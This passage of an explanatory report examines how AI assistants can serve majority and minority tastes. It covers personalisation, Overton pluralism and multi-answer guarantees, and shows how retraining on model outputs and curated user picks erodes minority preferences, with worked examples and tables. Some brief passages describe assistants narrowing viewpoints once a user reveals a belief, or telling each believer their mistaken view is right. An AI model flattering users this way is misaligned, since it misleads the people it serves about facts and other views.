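An assistant can also end up giving everyone the majority's answer because its evidence about each user is weak. Suppose it guesses each user's group from the conversation, and the guess is right 60% of the time for both groups. In the 70:30 population, 18% of users are minority members whom it correctly identifies (0.3 × 0.6), and 28% are majority members whom it mistakes for minority members (0.7 × 0.4). So even when the guess is "minority", the user is more likely to belong to the majority, and an assistant that maximises its chance of a suitable answer will ignore the guess. The guess becomes useful only once it is right more than 70% of the time, and this threshold rises as the minority gets smaller, reaching 90% for a minority of 10%.

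It is also hard to check whether personalisation has worked. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to score personalised answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and much larger models acting as judges did about as well. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, partly because outside raters have to guess how well an answer suits its intended user, who is best placed to judge it.

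Halpern and colleagues object to extreme personalisation on other grounds. They keep their set of reward models small, partly to avoid echo chambers and polarisation, so a user could choose from a few broad policies but not get one built around their every preference. There is some evidence for this worry. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. This is successful adaptation if the user wanted agreement, but a failure if they wanted to know what other people think.

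### Several views in one answer

On contested questions, an assistant can describe several positions instead of picking one. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. They count a response as Overton-pluralistic if it covers every reasonable answer, meaning every answer that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or that a significant part of the population would agree with. Asked whether a city should have more car-free streets, an assistant might set out the cases for expanding them widely, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access.

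This aim uses shares of opinion only to decide which views belong in the range, so a view that 10% of people hold can get as much space as one that 60% hold. Sorensen and colleagues hope this aim will encourage users to deliberate, but warn that a badly drawn range creates false balance. One remedy they suggest is to tell users how much support each answer has, which brings the proportions back as information.

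*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the range of viewpoints on a question models' answers represent. Each of 1,208 people in the United States considered three questions from a set of 60. They wrote their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Individual models covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints on average, and only 69% of viewpoints were covered by at least one of the eight. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

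The researchers also had to decide whether every viewpoint should count equally. One question about gun control had six viewpoints. An answer that covered only stricter laws, which 61% of participants favoured, and a mixed position with 5% support would score 0.33 if all six counted equally and 0.66 if they were weighted by number of supporters. On the weighted version, a model that represented only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that large groups' ratings vary more, which would make the threshold harder to reach. Whatever the cause, these models often failed to represent even the largest group, so favouring popular views doesn't fully explain their omissions.

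Engineers can train models to cover more views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), small models trained to do this did better, and with shorter answers, than larger models that were only told to include several views. Ordinary preference training may already push models in this direction. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of variety after training to the removal of poor answers and to longer answers that each combine several ideas. Studies of repetitive output usually compare whole answers, so they could overstate how much variety has been lost.

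Combining answers works for opinions but often fails for style. An assistant can explain two positions on gun control in one reply, but it can't make a reply both friendly and curt, or a bedtime story both frightening and soothing. Many of the tastes at issue in preference training conflict in this way.

### Several answers to choose from

An assistant can also give complete alternatives and let the user pick, which makes its output more like a recommender's list. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) compares a model that gives k answers to a prompt with a rival that gives one, and measures the share of users who like at least one of the k answers at least as much as the rival's. Cai and Zheng prove that some policy can guarantee a share of at least k/(k + 1) against every possible rival, and that no method can guarantee more for every population. The guaranteed share is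 a half with one answer, two-thirds with two and three-quarters with three. As k grows, it approaches 100%, which is what "universal alignment" means in the title.

The proof uses a contest in which k + 1 players each submit one answer and the user picks a winner. If they all draw their answers from the same policy, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. Cai and Zheng show that there is always a policy for which no player would gain by switching while the others keep using it. A rival facing k draws from that policy is in the position of a player who switches, so it beats all k answers at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

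Nash learning achieves the best guarantee for a single answer but gains almost nothing from offering more answers. When there is a clear majority favourite, a user who asks for three drafts gets three copies of it. A policy that keeps some probability on less common answers can do much better.

In the 70:30 population, three independent draws in proportion include the minority's answer 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) and the majority's 97% of the time. Overall, 88% of users see the kind of answer they want, compared with 70% under majority rule. With two draws the figure is 79%, and no other split between the two answers would do better, so in this example proportional sampling is the best rule for two independent answers even though it is the wrong rule for one. With three draws, the best policy gives the minority's answer about a 40% chance on each draw, more than its 30% share, because the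 majority's answer is already very likely to appear.

Independent draws are still wasteful. All three answers are the same kind 37% of the time, and it would take nine draws to give the minority's answer a 95% chance of appearing. Two deliberately different answers would suit everyone. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws for practical reasons, since a model trained to choose whole sets has to choose among far more possible outputs and can't generate the answers in parallel.

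The paper has no experiments with language models, and its guarantees assume that the user, or software acting for the user, picks the best answer. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that people may not want to read many answers and that automatic selectors make mistakes. A selector also needs to know the user's taste, so it has the same data problem as personalisation. If people read only the first answer, the guarantee for a policy designed for three answers covers only a quarter of users, compared with half for a policy designed for one. Choosing among several drafts makes sense for a poem or a logo but would be tiresome for routine requests.

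### Taste and fact

All of these aims assume that people want different things and that none of them is mistaken. But suppose 30% of people believe antibiotics cure colds. An assistant that samples opinions in proportion will say so 30% of the time. Majority rule avoids the error, but only because most people happen to be right. Max-min could raise the rate to half the time, since it gives extra weight to whichever group is least satisfied, and an assistant that adapts to each person's beliefs could tell every believer that they are right.

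Sorensen and colleagues separate correct answers from reasonable ones. They call an answer correct if people can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority from many backgrounds would agree with it. A designer has to check the evidence first and consider shares of opinion only if the evidence leaves the question open. Otherwise, a popular falsehood could pass as "reasonable" just because many people believe it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues followed a similar principle when they chose questions about values and left out ones that factual recall could settle.

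Many requests mix questions of fact with questions of values. How car-free streets affect traffic and air quality is a factual question, while how much weight to give shopkeepers' convenience is a matter of values. The factual part should be the same in every version of the answer, although one user may want it in two sentences and another in two pages.

Keeping them apart in training is harder. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already scored well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. It got better at predicting those preferences, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% on the two datasets with strong disagreement. On the summary data, where people mostly agreed, the scores barely changed. The drop was in a reward model, not an assistant's answers, but an assistant trained on those rewards could learn the same errors.

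## Whether retraining on a model's own outputs preserves proportions

Proportional shares can suit lists, sets of drafts and simulated populations, even if they are the wrong aim for many single answers, so it matters whether retraining would preserve them. In the simplest case, a model's outputs enter the next training set without anyone selecting among them. Real users do select, but this case isolates the effect of retraining, which can change the shares through a systematic bias in the model or through chance.

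### How far a small tilt can grow

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, use the example of a model that tags photos. Some people tag their photos by hand and others accept the model's tags. All the photos go online, and a company later collects them to train the next model. Suppose some photos of women in healthcare don't show whether the women are doctors or nurses, and two-thirds of the existing tags on such photos say "nurse". The most accurate model tags every such photo "nurse". If half of the new tags come from that model and the rest come from people who tag in the old proportion, five-sixths of the new tags say "nurse". A model that samples its tags, labeling a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse", keeps the share at two-thirds.

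Steck drew the same contrast between ranking and sampling for films, and Taori and Hashimoto cite calibrated recommendation as a precedent for their approach. They call a training method consistently calibrated to within δ if, whatever the mix of tags in the training data, a tag's share of the model's outputs is on average within δ of its share of those data.

In their set-up, each round adds m new human examples and k model outputs to all the earlier data. They prove that the model's shares never drift from the original human shares by more than

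(m + k)/m × δ,

however many rounds there are, provided that δ does not grow as the dataset does. To see where this comes from, suppose the data have already drifted by d. The next model is then off by up to d + δ. The new human examples have no drift, so the drift of the new batch as a whole is k/(m + k) × (d + δ). Drift stops growing when this equals d, which happens at d = kδ/m. The model is then off by d + δ, which is the bound.

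The table shows the result for a δ of 0.02, or two percentage points, assuming the tilt is always in the same direction and each batch is small compared with the existing data.

| Human share of new examples | Limit on the model's drift | Drift when the data have grown tenfold | Drift when the data have grown a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| One in ten | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
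| None | No limit | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Keeping old data in the training set slows the drift a great deal, even when there are no new human examples. If each version trained only on the newest batch, the model would approach the same limits much sooner. After twenty rounds, it would be off by about 0.18 if one example in ten were human, and by 0.42 if none were.

A model that has learned the probabilities to within δ and samples from them is calibrated to within δ for any statistic of this kind. A model that always picks the top option has no such guarantee, though some image classifiers that do this still behave like samplers. If a classifier has fitted every tag in its training data, including the arbitrary ones, it may tag similar new photos in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. This is a conjecture with experimental support, and Taori and Hashimoto rely on it for one of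 their tests.

### Tests on images and text

In that test, half of the training images showed dogs and the rest were spread over nine other classes. The first model trained on 50,000 images, and each of 90 rounds added 5,000 more. The share of images the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase in dog labels.

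The second test used photos of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the subjects were women. The first model already labelled the subject as a woman 90% of the time, so δ was about 0.20. When people supply half of the new labels, the bound allows a drift of 0.40. That would take the share past 100%, so the bound doesn't limit how far the share can rise. After 16 rounds, the model labelled the subject as a woman 95% of the time, or 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels. In categories where most subjects were men, the share labelled as women fell below 10%. The first model caused most of the minority's loss, and retraining removed much of the share that remained.

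For text, the researchers trained GPT-2 to complete sentences, with the model writing 80% of the new examples. They compared nucleus sampling with beam search. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely words that together hold 90% of the probability. Beam search looks for the most likely whole sentence, so it is closer to picking the top option. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in a completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The second increase exceeded the theoretical bound, which the researchers attributed to beam search's lack of a calibration guarantee.

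They also measured toxic language, which appeared in 23% of the original completions. Both first models produced it 14.5% of the time. By the end of retraining, that figure was unchanged with sampling and had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. Less toxicity is welcome, but the same pattern would be a loss for a harmless minority style. Sampling kept the model's share steady but well below the share in the data, so a stable share is not necessarily proportional.

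Training the model for five times as long made beam search behave more like sampling, and the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-word sequences were copied from the training data, so sampling seems the more practical remedy.

### What chance does to a rare taste

The bound applies to an average over many possible runs, but a company gets only one run. Even an unbiased model produces a finite number of outputs, so their proportions will differ a little from the model's probabilities.

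Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that unfiltered reuse of text follows Wright-Fisher drift, a population genetics model of how gene variants spread or die out by chance. If a taste has share μ and the next version trains only on M outputs, the expected share in the next round is still μ, with a variance of μ(1 − μ)/M. For a 10% taste and 100 outputs, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. If the share falls to 7% by chance, the next round starts from 7%, with no tendency to return to 10%.

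A taste whose share reaches zero can't return, because the model no longer produces any examples of it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that an option with starting share p eventually disappears with probability 1 − p. So a 10% taste vanishes in 90% of runs and replaces everything else in the other 10%. With more than two options, only one survives, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) notes that each option's chance of surviving equals its starting share.

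Suppose an assistant faces 1,000 unrelated questions of taste, each with a 10% minority. After enough rounds of retraining on its own outputs, it would always give the majority's answer on about 900 questions and always give the minority's on about 100. The minority's average share would still be about 10%, so an audit that checked only the average could miss that no question still gets both answers.

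An option can take a long time to disappear. Suresh and colleagues prove that an option with n examples in the original data survives k rounds of retraining with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/k). An option with 100 examples therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds, which is about three weeks at Cursor's pace of one round every five hours. The same bound applies to an option with a million examples lasting a million rounds, or about 570 years at that pace.

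Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a similar calculation to argue that chance alone would take trillions of models to reduce web-scale text to a single outcome. That is reassuring for language in general, but less so for a particular taste, since a company may have only a few hundred comparisons that bear on it. The rarest tastes are also the most likely to be lost by chance. A 1% taste has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100 outputs, compared with about 0.003% for a 10% taste.

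### What keeping old data changes

Keeping all the earlier data makes the loop behave like a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) shows that the mix of colours settles at a random value, which the first few draws largely determine. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. The result is more predictable when the urn starts with more balls. If it starts with 10 minority balls out of 100, the final minority share is typically within about 3 percentage points of 10%. If it starts with 1 out of 10, the share ends below 1% in roughly one run in eleven.

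Adding reference data, meaning training data that the model's own outputs did not shape, pulls a taste's share back towards its original value and can bring the taste back after it has disappeared. The table compares these options for a model with no tilt, when a taste starts with 10 of 100 examples and each round adds 100 more.

| What each version trains on | What happens to the 10% taste |
|---|---|
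| Only the previous version's outputs | Disappears in 90% of runs, takes over in 10% |
| All earlier data plus the new outputs | Settles at a fixed share, typically 2 to 3 points from 10% |
| Half new outputs, half new reference data | Keeps varying around 10%, typically by 3 to 4 points |
| Nine-tenths new outputs, one-tenth new reference data | Keeps varying around 10%, typically by about 7 points |

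Research on model collapse, in which models get progressively worse as they train on their predecessors' outputs, has found the same difference between replacing and keeping data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Later models got progressively worse at predicting real stories when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but did as well as the first model or better when the new stories were added to it.

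They also proved a version of this for linear models. If each round's data replace the earlier data, error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If each round's data are added to the earlier data instead, the new data in round i are only 1/i of the total, so they add error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... stays below 1.65, so total error stays bounded.

But a bound on total error doesn't guarantee that rare features survive. In the same paper, models that generated faces still produced both men and women when data accumulated, but they no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement about how serious it is. They expect that models trained on a growing mix of real and synthetic data will avoid a catastrophic rise in average error, but that some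 rare data will be lost. They consider it unclear how much will be lost and how quickly.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies that it had largely written itself, without keeping earlier data, and tested how well it recognised the occupations of real men and women. In one version, the model was given the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of human-written biographies and wrote the rest. Over five rounds, the typical gap in accuracy between men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. Among nurses, about 9% of whom are men in the test data, the model was less accurate on men, and the gap grew from 9 to 43 points.

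In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The overall gap rose to 18.8 points and then fell to 13.5. This fall may not be a recovery, because the model's accuracy at recognising occupations also fell, from 80% to 72%, and its score on a general knowledge test dropped to about the level of guessing. The gap for individual occupations also fluctuated between rounds, so the figure for nurses may be partly noise.

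### Where the research stands in 2026

As of 2026, researchers broadly agree that a retraining loop with no real data eventually fails and that keeping enough real data limits the average error. Storing and training on all the accumulated data gets expensive, but *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that training on a sample of it also reduces the problem in experiments.

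Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extend the theory to models that learn from one another. In their framework, a model can avoid collapse without seeing any human data itself, as long as the models it learns from have a path back to a reliable source. But even with a reliable source, it collapses if it also keeps learning from a model that trains only on its own outputs. The theory covers linear regression and a broad family of statistical estimators, and it measures overall error, so it doesn't show whether a rare taste would survive.

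Other results are less encouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The error can still be bounded, since a model can stop improving without getting worse. In *Model non-collapse*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2025) directly studied the estimation of shares. They found that accumulation prevents complete degeneration, but that estimates can still be much less accurate when it isn't known which examples came from the original source. This is a reason to label model outputs when storing them.

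### Repeating the proportional rule

More data reduces the effect of chance but not a systematic bias. Kim and colleagues' method has a small bias of this kind whenever pairwise comparisons leave people's first choices uncertain. They don't study retraining, so the illustration that follows is not one of their results.

In the earlier example with three answers, first choices of 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C led to a policy that gives A 58.3% of the time, B 25% and C 16.7%. Suppose a company collects its next comparisons from simulated people whose first choices match that policy and whose lower choices follow the same pattern as before.

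Let c be the share whose first choice is C. The method's upper limits for B and C equal their true shares, but A's is too high by c, because people who like C best still choose A over B. The limits therefore add up to 1 + c, and dividing by that total gives C a next share of

c / (1 + c).

C's share falls from 1/5 to 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and so on. B's share shrinks at the same rate, and A gains what they lose.

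| Rounds of training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people's first choices) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 58.3% | 25% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 64.3% | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 20 | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 95 | 97.5% | 1.5% | 1% |

C loses half its share in five rounds, even with unlimited data and perfect sampling. The decline then slows because the tilt depends on C's own share, but it never stops. With only two options there is no tilt, so a 51:49 split stays at 51:49 apart from random variation. Asking people directly for their favourite would remove the tilt with three options too.

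Reference data would also help. If half of each round's comparisons came from the original population, C would settle at about 14.8%. If only a tenth did, C would settle at about 9.7%, with A and B together just above 90%. A cut-off like the one in nucleus sampling, if applied to whole answers, would then remove C completely.

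## What happens when users choose which outputs are kept

Chance and small training errors can change a taste's share of a model's outputs even when nobody selects among them. Users' choices about which outputs to keep can push out a minority taste much faster. The size of this effect depends on whether users share one preference or belong to groups that want different things.

### How a small advantage compounds

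The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like best. The public dataset JourneyDB contains pictures that users picked this way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if each new model trains on such choices.

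In their version of the loop, a user sees K outputs and keeps one. An output with reward r has appeal w = e^r, and the user keeps it with probability w divided by the total appeal of all K outputs. With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next model trains only on the kept outputs and reproduces each output's share of them exactly.

If K is large, each option appears among the candidates about as often as the model produces it. Option x makes up a share p(x) of the candidates, and its share of their total appeal is also its share of the kept outputs:

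next p(x) = p(x) × w(x) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average appeal of the model's outputs. Options with above-average appeal gain share, and the rest lose it.

Suppose a model splits 70:30 between two kinds of answer, and users find the majority's kind 10% more appealing. A user shown one of each would keep the majority's kind 52.4% of the time, which is close to indifference. The average appeal is 0.7 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.07, so after one round the minority's kind falls to 0.3/1.07, or 28.0%. Both shares are divided by the same average, so the odds in favor of the majority's kind grow by 10% every round and reach 7/3 × 1.1^n after n rounds.

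| Rounds of selection | Majority's kind | Minority's kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 72.0% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Nothing in the formula slows the growth in the odds. Each round raises the average appeal by the variance of w divided by w̄, so the shares stop changing only when all remaining outputs are equally appealing. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K of two or more, the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward.

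They also link this process closely to RLHF. When K is large, t rounds of selection have the same effect as training once on the reward with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round. A company that repeatedly trains on users' picks is therefore maximising a reward, even if it never builds a reward model.

Showing fewer candidates slows the process. In the example, the odds grow by about 7.4% in the first round with four candidates, as in Midjourney, and by about 5% with two. With two candidates, the minority's kind would take about twenty rounds to reach 14%, compared with ten when there are many candidates.

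Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and frogs. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes within ten rounds. When the reward was instead the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the class shares still grew steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A score meant to measure quality could skew an assistant's outputs in the same way if it were higher for some tastes than others.

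### Two groups that choose separately

These results assume that all users share one set of rewards. Users would also keep the majority's kind 52.4% of the time if 52.4% of them always wanted it and the rest never did, but with those users the loop leads to a very different result.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied populations divided in this way. Their loop has two groups with different rewards. For each output that enters the training set, the first group makes the choice with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. With many candidates, the update becomes

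next p(x) = p(x) × [q × w₁(x)/w̄₁ + (1 − q) × w₂(x)/w̄₂].

The formula divides an output's appeal to each group by the average appeal of outputs to that group, so each group always supplies its full share of the kept outputs, even if few candidates suit it. Suppose 30% of the choices come from people who want only answer B, and the model currently gives B 10% of the time. For this group, B is ten times as appealing as the average output, so B's share is multiplied by 0.3 × 10 = 3 and returns to 30%. If the model gave B 60% of the time, the same calculation would halve its share, a correction that doesn't happen when a single group makes all the choices.

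Falahati and colleagues prove that the first group's option tends to a share of q if neither group's choices do much to reinforce the other's option. Here q is the first group's share of the choices, which may differ from its share of the people. Maximizing the Nash objective, with each group's welfare weighted by its share of the choices, gives the same result.

A taste has little protection in this loop unless the people who hold it help choose which outputs are kept. The proof assumes that outputs which neither group rates close to its best lose share in every round, so they eventually disappear, even if other people prefer them. One of the paper's image tests had a similar result. It used three reward models trained on human judgments of pictures, and when only two of them were used for selection, the outputs became almost as uniform on the third as they did under a single reward.

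### When one group's choices help the other

Real groups overlap in their tastes. Someone who prefers curt replies will sometimes keep a friendly one, especially if most of the candidates are friendly. Falahati and colleagues call this leakage. The factor κ₁ is an upper limit on how appealing the first group finds the other option relative to its own, and κ₂ is the same limit for the second group. If κ₁ is 0.1, members of the first group find the other option at most a tenth as appealing as their own, so when choosing between one of each, they would keep it at most one time in eleven.

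To find the least the first group can end up with, let a be its option's share and ignore any help from the second group. The first group makes q of the choices, and at least a/(a + κ₁(1 − a)) of those go to its own option. The next share is therefore at least

q × a / (a + κ₁(1 − a)).

Once the shares have settled, this can't be more than a, which means that a is at least (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁). The same argument for the second group gives an upper limit:

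(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) ≤ a ≤ q/(1 − κ₂).

If a group makes 20% of the choices and both factors are 0.1, its option's share ends up between 11% and 22%. If both factors are 0.25, the range is zero to 27%, so the option is not guaranteed to survive.

Leakage hurts small groups most because they see few outputs they want. If 10% of the candidates suit the smaller group and κ₁ is 0.25, only 31% of the group's choices go to its own option (0.1/(0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9)), and the other 69% reinforce the majority's option.

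The update also gives an exact answer in a simple case. Suppose all outputs of one kind are equally appealing, and people in both groups pick the other group's option from a pair with the same probability e. The first group's option then settles at

a = (q − e)/(1 − 2e),

or disappears if e is at least q.

| Group's share of choices | e = 0 | e = 5% | e = 10% | e = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 27.8% | 25% | 16.7% |
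| 20% | 20% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |

A κ of 0.25 corresponds to an e of 20%, so in this case the 20% group's option does disappear at the point where the example's guarantee no longer holds. A 10% group must choose much more consistently than a 30% group to keep any share. This is hard to achieve on questions of style, where people's choices often vary from day to day.

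### How many outputs people choose from

The result also depends on users having many candidates to choose from. Suppose there is no leakage, so users always keep the kind they want if they see it. With only two candidates, a rare option with share b appears in about 2b of the pairs. If 30% of users want it, they see only 30% of those pairs, so its share falls to about 0.6b, a loss of about 40% each round.

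Each round of selection multiplies a rare option's share by about K × q, where K is the number of candidates each user chooses from and q is the share of users who prefer that option. The option can survive only if this product is above one, so an option preferred by 30% of users needs at least four candidates, and one preferred by 10% needs at least eleven. Solving the update for each K gives the share at which the option settles.

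| Candidates per choice | Option wanted by 30% | Option wanted by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 12% | 0% |
| 8 | 28% | 0% |
| 16 | 29.9% | 6.7% |
| Very many | 30% | 10% |

In a simple simulation, Falahati and colleagues tested only 16 to 1,024 candidates. A person is unlikely to read 16 versions of an email. Two to four is more realistic, and with so few candidates, even users with perfectly consistent tastes can lose most or all of their share.

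Assistants usually give one answer, so users can't choose between several. Suppose a company keeps an answer whenever the user likes it, and 30% of users like only B while the rest like only A. If the model gives B 30% of the time, 9% of all answers are B answers given to users who like B, and 49% are A answers given to users who like A. B's share of the kept answers is then 9/58, or 15.5%, and after another round it is 7.3%. The share falls because fewer users like B and each of them sees fewer answers they like. Giving every user's kept answers the same total weight would bring B back to 30%, if each user had liked at least one answer.

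### Tests with small groups

In simulations that applied the update directly to artificial data, Falahati and colleagues found final shares close to q. The share was 9.0% to 9.5% when q was 0.1, and 39.7% to 39.9% when q was 0.4. In another simulation, the outputs were points on a plane and each group wanted points near its own target. The model kept two clusters when the targets were far apart, but the clusters merged into a compromise as the distance between the targets fell to about two units.

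The results on CIFAR-10 images fit the theory less well. The test used the same general set-up as Ferbach and colleagues, with 25 rounds and two groups that each wanted one class of image. The researchers measured class entropy, which is zero if every image is in the same class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. The last column below shows what the entropy would be if the two classes had exactly the shares the theory predicts and no other images were left.

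| Smaller group's share of choices (q) | Measured entropy | Entropy at the predicted shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.098 | 0.693 |
| 0.4 | 0.791 | 0.673 |
| 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.611 |
| 0.2 | 0.113 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.325 |
| 0 | 0.032 | 0 |

With q at 0.5 or 0.4, the output stayed varied, with some images from other classes. At 0.3 it nearly collapsed to a single class. An entropy of 0.036 means that more than 99% of the images were in one class, about the same as when the smaller group had no say. The figures don't fall steadily, so the small differences between the last four rows may be noise, but the smaller group clearly got far less than 30% of the output.

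Falahati and colleagues describe this as partial collapse towards the dominant preference. The theory assumes many candidates and a model that reproduces the kept outputs perfectly, and the gap could be explained if either assumption failed. The outputs preferred by a group with 30% of the choices nearly disappeared in the kind of test where the theory predicts they would persist.

Small groups did much better when no group was dominant. With five groups that each made 20% of the choices, entropy was 1.687, slightly above the 1.609 of five equally common classes. When a 20% group faced a single 80% group, at least 97% of images ended up in one class. This suggests that how well a minority does depends on the size of the other groups as well as its own.

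The tests on text provide little evidence about minorities. In one, two simulated groups preferred texts of different lengths from a small version of GPT-2. The model started from 1,000 passages, and in each of 20 rounds the researchers selected 200 texts, trained the model on them and generated more. The further apart the two preferred lengths were, the more varied the model's output lengths remained. However, each group always made half of the choices, so the test provides no evidence about what happens to a smaller group. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of text lengths, which would also be high if the model wrote texts of every length and often satisfied neither group.

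Another test used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a larger language model, with one reward for helpfulness and one for safety. Over 30 rounds, alternating between the two rewards kept both scores competitive, while selecting outputs by only one lowered the score on the other. Alternating also kept the outputs more varied, with about 60% of word pairs distinct, compared with 47% to 49% for a single reward. The weights were again equal. Most users want both helpfulness and safety, so these rewards poorly represent two groups with opposed tastes.

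### When tastes follow the outputs

So far this section has treated the groups' tastes as fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences move towards whatever the model produces. They cite earlier experiments in which writing assistants with a built-in opinion shifted their users' views.

Their model describes users' preference as a list of numbers, one for each feature of an output, such as its topic or tone. After each round of selection and retraining, the preference moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new outputs:

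next preference = (1 − β) × current preference + β × average features of the outputs.

If the model trains only on selected outputs, any option with distinctive features can take over. The proof covers an option that starts with at least three-quarters of the outputs and is already close to what users prefer. The other options' shares then shrink towards zero, and users come to prefer the winner completely. With fixed preferences, the most appealing option wins whatever the starting shares. When preferences change in response to the outputs, the winner can depend on the starting point, so users could come to prefer whatever the model produced most often early on.

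Wei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. When users initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they preferred cats, cats took over. This shows lock-in, but it is weak evidence that changing preferences cause it. β was 0.01, so about 82% of the weight was still on the original preference after 20 rounds, and the outputs were moving towards that preference anyway. Selection under a fixed preference would have produced much the same result. Wei and colleagues also found that changing β mainly altered how fast preferences moved and did not prevent lock-in.

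The model also combines all users' preferences into one, so it can represent a change in the population's average taste, but not a minority that keeps its taste while the majority's changes.

Wei and colleagues prove that if every round includes enough reference data, the system has one stable outcome, which it reaches from any starting point. The proof's condition for "enough" is very conservative. Even when users' preferences are weak, selected outputs can make up no more than a sixth of the training data. For preferences as strong as those in the experiments, they would have to make up less than about one in ten billion training examples.

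In practice, much less reference data seems to work. When 90% of each round's data came from the original images, with all ten classes equally common, the classes' shares stayed close to equal whether users initially preferred planes or cats. This is a fairly easy test because the reference data alone guarantee each class about 9% of the training set. When half the data came from the original images and users initially preferred planes, four classes that the researchers wanted to protect (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) each fell to between 5.9% and 7.7%.

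### Whose tastes the reference data hold

If reference data make up half of the training set and 30% of them favour an option, that option makes up at least 15% of the training set, whatever users select. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the whole distribution can move, but that limit protects minorities less. With four candidates and one selected output for every ten reference examples, the KL divergence from the reference data is at most 0.357. With a 70:30 reference split, a model that has dropped the 30% option entirely has exactly that divergence. Mixing in reference data at the same ten-to-one ratio guarantees the option at least 27% of the training set.

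Taori and Hashimoto's bound on drift assumed that users don't select among the model's outputs. When they do, the shares settle where the effect of the reference data offsets the effect of users' choices. The next table uses the first example, in which everyone finds the majority's kind 10% more appealing and chooses from many candidates. It shows the share at which the minority's kind settles when it makes up 30% or 10% of the reference data.

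| Reference data in each round | Reference data are 30% minority | Reference data are 10% minority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One-tenth | 18% | 5.6% |
| Half | 28% | 9.2% |
| Nine-tenths | 29.8% | 9.9% |

A moderate amount of reference data stops the collapse, but the result depends heavily on what the data contain. Suppose 30% of users have a taste that only 10% of the paid annotators share. If the annotators' examples are the reference data, using more of them brings the taste's share of outputs closer to 10%, regardless of how many users have it. In the long run, the loop would settle at the wrong share, whatever the starting shares were.

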